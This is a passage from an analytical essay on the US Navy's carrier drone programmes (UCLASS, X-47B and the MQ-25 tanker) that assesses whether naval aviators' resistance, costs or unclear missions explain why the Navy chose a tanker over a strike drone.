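In 2017, GAO noted that the Navy had not completed an official cost estimate for the tanker but did not expect development to cost more than $5 billion.

### The MQ-25 since 2018

The tanker was supposed to be affordable and relatively quick to field. To keep it simple, the Navy cut the key requirements from seven to two: operating from a carrier and refuelling other aircraft. The goal is to deliver at least 14,000 pounds (6,350 kg) of fuel 500 nautical miles (930 km) from the ship. According to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), that is about what a Super Hornet can deliver and less than earlier Navy tankers could.

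Boeing won a fixed-price development contract in August 2018, worth $805 million according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *MQ-25 Stingray CBARS*. In February 2018, the Navy had expected the aircraft to be ready for initial service in 2026, which surprised Work, who had hoped for an earlier date. According to a later edition of the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, the Navy saw a chance to move the date up to 2024 after awarding the contract, and paid for extra equipment and earlier production of test aircraft.

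That plan failed. Boeing's own demonstrator flew in 2019 and refuelled another aircraft in 2021, but it lacked features of the aircraft the Navy had ordered. The first of the Navy's aircraft did not fly until April 2026, about five years late. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2025) lists design and construction problems and the pandemic's effects on suppliers. The Pentagon's 2026 programme report added production difficulties and a strike. It estimated that the aircraft would enter initial service in 2029, four years later than first planned. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reported GAO's lower estimate of the delay, two and a half years, and a warning that design changes after testing could lengthen it.

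The Navy approved early production in May 2026, a month after the first flight. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, had already objected to an earlier plan to base that decision on flights by Boeing's demonstrator, which had a different internal structure, fuel system and ground station. In *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, written before the April flight, the office concluded that there was too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 would be effective in service. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy installed the first carrier control station for the MQ-25 on the USS George H.W. Bush in 2024, and in 2026 the USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first fully operational carrier compatible with the aircraft.

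The Pentagon now expects the programme to cost $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or $255.8 million each. GAO's estimate, which leaves out military construction, is $218 million each. Both figures include development, so they are not directly comparable with the $75 million implied by the UCLASS cap. Even so, they are far above the price of the cheap aircraft that Work described. Testing is due to continue until late 2029.

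The MQ-25 has not become a combat aircraft either. In 2017 the Navy planned to make it easy to add weapons, better radars and the ability to receive fuel. As of August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed only refuelling and surveillance as its missions. Navy officials call it a "pathfinder" for later drones that might do more.

This record does not show that the supporters of UCLASS were right, because a stealthy strike drone would have been just as hard to fit into a carrier's operations and would have needed stealth and weapons developed as well. If a tanker needed nearly eight years from contract to first flight, the officials who told Work that the F-35C would be quicker were probably right. But Work also expected the tanker to lead to an uncrewed future, and if the Navy waits to learn from it before building a strike drone, every delay to the MQ-25 will delay the strike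 drone too.

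## What participants and comparative studies say about resistance

The budget records show what the Navy asked for and when, but little about why its officers preferred one drone to another. Writers who blame resistance have drawn on theories of military innovation and on officers' statements, some of them anonymous.

### The argument by elimination

Turner and Wickert wrote their paper with Richard Shipe, a professor of acquisition at the National Defense University. They list three reasons why an organisation might fail to adopt an invention: it doesn't work or nobody needs it, it has no route from research into procurement, or people resist the change. They judged that UCLASS met a real need with mature technology. They also thought it had a route into procurement, because the JROC had approved the requirement and Congress's support assured the money. They were left with resistance to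 change as the explanation.

This list has no separate category for cost. Lack of funding appears only as something that can keep an invention from moving from research to procurement, and the paper dismisses it by pointing to Congress's enthusiasm. But extra money from Congress did not settle whether the Navy could afford the aircraft in the long term.

Their own paper gives reasons to doubt that it could. The cost cap allowed about $75 million for each drone, but they cite $412 million, including development, for each F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, and the manufacturer's price of $98 million to $116 million for an F-35. They also quote a Pentagon official who defended the weaker 2012 requirement by saying, "we can't afford to start programs that we can't finish." The Congressional Research Service also thought the 2012 change "appeared to be budget-driven".

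Martinage, a supporter of a strike drone whom Turner and Wickert quote, countered that it would be cheaper to own than a crewed jet. The Navy wouldn't need extra aircraft for training pilots, so it could buy about half as many and fly them less than half as often. The argument about lifetime costs is reasonable, but the Navy would have had to pay for development first.

The third category is also very broad, covering both self-interest and disagreement about whether an invention is needed. An admiral who sincerely believed that the fleet would get more use from a surveillance drone would count as resisting. So even if the process of elimination worked, it would not show that anyone was protecting pilots.

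### Theories of military innovation

Turner and Wickert use the work of the political scientist James Q. Wilson to explain why the Navy would resist. Wilson argued that organisations readily accept inventions that help with their existing tasks, but resist those that change the tasks themselves. Before the Second World War, many navies bought aeroplanes as scouts and launched them from battleships so that the captain could see further. It was a bigger change when navies massed aircraft on carriers and treated them as a new form of naval warfare. Turner and Wickert compare the tanker to the scout plane because it helps crewed jets do what they already do, whereas a strike drone might have replaced them.

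The comparison describes the outcome well, but a Navy with no attachment to pilots might also have chosen a tanker, since it was using Super Hornet flights for refuelling. There is some evidence that naval aviation leaned toward a tanker early. In 2013 Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, then the Navy's director of air warfare, described a UCLASS the size of an F-14 that could refuel the fighter fleet.

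Barry Posen studied the French, British and German armed forces between the world wars and argued that officers are attached to the methods they know. In his theory, major change happens when civilian leaders see a growing threat and force the change through, with help from "mavericks" in uniform. Turner and Wickert think the struggle between Congress and the Navy fits this theory exactly. Congress worried about China and pushed for a strike drone, but no maverick in the Navy had enough influence to see it through.

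However, civilians were on both sides. Robert Work, who chose the tanker, was a civilian official, and the White House had wanted a drone for hunting terrorists. *Pentagon Altered UCLASS Requirements for Counterterrorism Mission* (USNI News, 2013) reported that Pentagon leaders had turned the Navy's planned long-range strike drone into a less capable one for counterterrorism, but Turner and Wickert say that the Navy asked for the reduction. If USNI News was right, the Navy's superiors cut back its more ambitious plan, which is nearly the reverse of what Posen's theory predicts.

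*Navy Shifts Plans to Acquire a Tougher UCLASS* (USNI News, November 2013) reported that the Navy now wanted a design it could adapt over time to more dangerous airspace. This is hard to reconcile with Turner and Wickert's account, in which the Navy steadily weakened the requirement for five years, although critics such as Martinage doubted that the later upgrades would be possible.

Turner and Wickert found less support for theories based on rivalry. Stephen Rosen's theory depends on competition within a service, with younger officers rising through a new branch, but the Navy had created no drone branch. Owen Cote and Harvey Sapolsky emphasise competition between services, but the Air Force had left the joint drone programme to work on a bomber. The lack of a drone branch may matter more than Turner and Wickert allow. If few officers' careers depended on UCLASS, it could lose a budget contest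 without anyone trying to cancel it.

### Grant's ten cases

Grant tested explanations of this kind on ten drone programmes from 1991 to 2015, five from the Air Force and five from the Navy. He sorted the programmes by capability. The high-end group included the Navy's X-47 and UCLASS and the Air Force's X-45 and DarkStar, a stealthy surveillance drone. The middle group included the Reaper, and the low-end group included the Predator. He then classed each outcome as rejection, weak adoption or strong adoption.

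He mainly used process tracing, which means reconstructing the decisions in each case to identify the causes. To compare the programmes, he asked the same questions about each one, covering military need, support from institutions such as Congress and industry, the culture of the services, and social attitudes to war.

Grant found that no single cause explained the pattern. The drones the services adopted all filled a gap, used mature technology and had consistent funding. Institutional factors had the most influence overall, while culture mainly affected how quickly and fully a service took up a drone. He concluded that culture significantly affected the X-47 and UCLASS, but he also blamed disputes over their purpose, unstable budgets and competition with crewed fighters for money.

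The Air Force cases are evidence that fighter pilots don't always oppose armed drones. Generals Ronald Fogleman and John Jumper, both fighter pilots who led the Air Force, fought for control of the Predator and pushed to arm it. But the service bought it in large numbers only under pressure from Defense Secretary Robert Gates. The Predator also flew mostly where enemies had weak air defences, so it threatened fighter pilots' main work less than a stealthy strike drone would have.

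All four high-end programmes, which were also the most technically ambitious, ended in rejection. Grant could not isolate the effect of culture because there was no similar drone that a service had adopted to compare them with. He acknowledged relying partly on his own judgement to decide how much each factor mattered. He also counted the X-47 as a rejected innovation, although the Navy had built the X-47B as a test bed.

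### What naval officers told him

Grant listed twelve interviewees. Seven were on the Navy side, and five of those worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he was writing his dissertation. He acknowledged that choosing people who were easy to reach had introduced some bias, and wished he had interviewed more people who had worked closely on the programmes.

Captain Edward McCabe, who held the school's chair in air warfare, told Grant that naval aviators had fought the X-47 and UCLASS until the programs went away. This is the most direct accusation in the interviews, but Grant gives no example of a decision that the aviators changed. McCabe had flown the P-3 and E-6, large aircraft that operate from land, so he was describing carrier pilots as an outsider.

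Captain Markus Gudmundsson, who had flown carrier jets, linked the hostility to pilots' pride in their landings. The Navy grades every carrier landing, and the grades are part of pilots' identity. A drone that lands itself calls into question what makes them special, and he thought a kind of groupthink had set in. This could explain why pilots disliked the X-47B, but not why the Navy preferred a tanker to a strike drone, because the tanker also has to land on a carrier without a pilot aboard.

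Captain Michael Wallace disagreed that pilots were emotionally opposed. He had flown F-14s and F/A-18s and commanded a carrier air wing from 2011 to 2013, so he was the best placed of the three to describe carrier squadrons at the time. He said aviators found the technology exciting but nobody had given them a compelling use for it. He thought they would have welcomed a drone that took on their most dangerous tasks, such as attacking air defences. He pointed out that the air wing was pleased when Predators and Reapers became able to send video directly to F/A-18 cockpits over Iraq and Afghanistan.

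Vice Admiral Ann Rondeau, the school's president, gave some support to both views. She said the Navy's culture strongly favoured crewed aircraft, but also that the service had never developed an overall idea of how and why to use drones against ships. A pilot attached to crewed aircraft may be quicker to find a drone's purpose unclear, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

A more practical reason for reluctance is the shortage of space on a carrier. Several of Grant's interviewees said that each new type of aircraft needs its own spare parts, storage and trained maintenance crews. The Navy would have had to take something else off the ship to make room for a strike drone. The tanker needs space too, but it also frees Super Hornets from refuelling.

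Grant's account of who supported which drone also complicates the idea that aviators were protecting their own. He says the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Greenert, and the Navy Secretary, Ray Mabus, were among those who wanted the more capable strike aircraft. Greenert's position is puzzling, since he had signed the 2013 document with the reduced requirements. On the other side, Grant lists Admiral James Winnefeld, who chaired the JROC, and the Navy staff's aviation and intelligence branches. Winnefeld had been a fighter pilot, which fits the idea, but the strike drone's most prominent supporter in the Senate, John McCain, had flown attack jets from carriers.

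### The claim about the next crewed fighter

*UCLASS Requirements Shifted To Preserve Navy’s Next Generation Fighter* (2014), a USNI News report by Dave Majumdar and Sam LaGrone, made the most direct claim that the Navy was protecting crewed aircraft. It said the Navy had reduced the drone's stealth and striking power in large part to preserve a crewed F/A-XX, the planned replacement for the Super Hornet. Sources in industry, the Pentagon and the Navy described "bureaucratic and cultural resistance" to putting uncrewed aircraft on carriers.

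The sources were anonymous, and those in industry may have had a commercial interest in what the Navy bought, but the claim came from people in several institutions and concerned UCLASS itself rather than drones in general. It is less clear what they meant by preserving the fighter. Officers might have been defending its future budget, its missions or the pilot's place in the cockpit. A budget motive would not be specific to drones, since two crewed aircraft could also have competed for money.

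The report also gave a third explanation for a change that others had attributed to tight budgets and demand for counter-terrorism. All three could be true, since an officer who wanted a crewed fighter would have had little reason to object when the Pentagon cut the drone to save money.

### Aviators in command

In *Winged Luddites* (2022), Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch accused naval aviation's leaders of deliberately holding back carrier drones. They reported that aviators made up 26 percent of the Navy's admirals in 2015. When they wrote, aviators also commanded the Pacific Fleet, four of the Navy's numbered fleets, Indo-Pacific Command and five of the nine carrier strike groups.

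They also examined their own unit, Carrier Air Wing Two. Thirty of its leaders, or nearly 52 percent, had graduated from the Navy's fighter weapons school or its test pilot school, compared with 19.9 percent of all naval aviators. They argued that these graduates train younger officers to think as they do, and so pass on their resistance.

These figures show that aviators had the opportunity to influence decisions, but not that they used it against drones. The 26 percent figure means that about three-quarters of admirals were not aviators. The list of commanders dates from six years after UCLASS ended, and fleet commanders do not decide what the Navy buys. The air wing figures show whom the Navy promotes, but the study did not test whether weapons school graduates oppose drones more than other pilots do.

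Admiral Samuel Paparo, one of the commanders they counted, is a counterexample. A former fighter pilot, he led the Pacific Fleet at the time and later, as head of Indo-Pacific Command, promoted a plan to use swarms of drones against a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The authors concede that being an aviator does not commit anyone to a particular view, and two of the three flew in Super Hornets.

### Pilots' jobs and machines' decisions

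Opposition to losing pilots' jobs is different from opposition to letting machines make combat decisions. The QH-50, an earlier armed Navy drone, illustrates the first kind. In the 1960s, destroyers carried this small uncrewed helicopter, which could drop torpedoes on submarines while a person controlled it from the ship. According to a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute essay, pilots wanted nothing to do with it, so ship's officers operated it as a side job, often with little training. Congress stopped funding it after crewed helicopters improved.

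The essay attributes this to pilots' sense of identity, but the aircraft had other problems. Grant reports that the Navy built 786 and lost about half. Poor training may have contributed to the losses, and if so, the pilots' indifference did harm. But an aircraft with that record would have been vulnerable anyway.

Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, observed that resistance to drones in many military roles persisted even when a person controlled the use of force, which suggests that combat autonomy was not the main objection. In his best example, Air Force pilots flew Predators with a joystick from a mock cockpit, while Army enlisted soldiers directed a nearly identical aircraft from a console. The Air Force was also reluctant to let one person control several drones.

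There is also some evidence of the second kind of opposition. McCabe told Grant that people in the Navy expected an armed drone's technology to be foolproof and expected a human to be in control for as long as it carried weapons. Any risk of losing communications made such a drone unacceptable to most military professionals. That attitude would have been a serious obstacle for a drone in contested airspace, where an enemy could jam its signals.

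The two objections can reinforce each other. If a drone needs a human supervisor, and jamming means the supervisor must be nearby, the Navy still needs a crewed aircraft close to the fight. Spataro and colleagues thought aviators were using this argument to justify another crewed fighter. They cited studies in which groups of autonomous drones stayed effective after losing up to 90 percent of their communications, and suggested supervising the drones from existing aircraft such as the E-2 Hawkeye radar plane. Humans would set the drones' aims and could stop them, but would not necessarily take part in each attack. This goes well beyond the public requirements for UCLASS.

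The Navy's later plans mostly kept a pilot in charge. In March 2016, a month after the switch to a tanker, Manazir described a formation of one F-35 and three drones in which a single pilot would control a front 100 miles (160 km) wide. Spataro and colleagues wrote that by 2022 the Air Force was considering aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot, while the Navy seemed to be treating its next fighter as a choice between crewed and uncrewed. They feared that this would let the Navy declare autonomy immature and commit to a crewed aircraft for decades.

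In the 2025 podcast episode *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, Macdonald and Schneider said that the Navy was working with the Air Force on a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, but that the Navy was mainly interested in ship-launched missiles and uncrewed vessels.

Like carrier pilots, the Air Force prefers to have crewed fighters lead drones, and it centred its drone plans on that arrangement. The drones might be partly or fully autonomous and carry weapons to attack air and ground targets. The Air Force's willingness to consider that much autonomy suggests that pilots accept armed drones more easily when the drones support a crewed jet than when they replace it.

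### The case in writing on military AI

Writers on military autonomy often mention the X-47B, but not always as an example of resistance. Scharre's 2014 article named it only as a sign of America's lead in robotics, and drew its evidence of resistance mainly from the Army and the Air Force. Grant quotes a stronger statement from Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) about "intense cultural resistance" to giving combat jobs to uncrewed systems. Grant uses the quotation to show that the problem extended beyond the Air Force, not to explain the fate of the X-47B.

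Spataro and colleagues present the X-47B as a victim of resistance, but they conflate it with UCLASS. They write that the Navy cancelled the X-47B programme in 2015 while Congress was asking for missions beyond surveillance. The argument with Congress was actually about UCLASS, and their version makes it look as if the Navy gave up a working combat aircraft.

Macdonald and Schneider make a similar mistake, saying that the Navy cancelled the X-47 in 2016 after spending $1.4 billion, but they blame an "identity crisis" rather than pilots. They argue that a drone with unclear missions, or too many, becomes expensive and late. This fairly describes UCLASS, but not the X-47B, which had one narrow purpose and achieved it.
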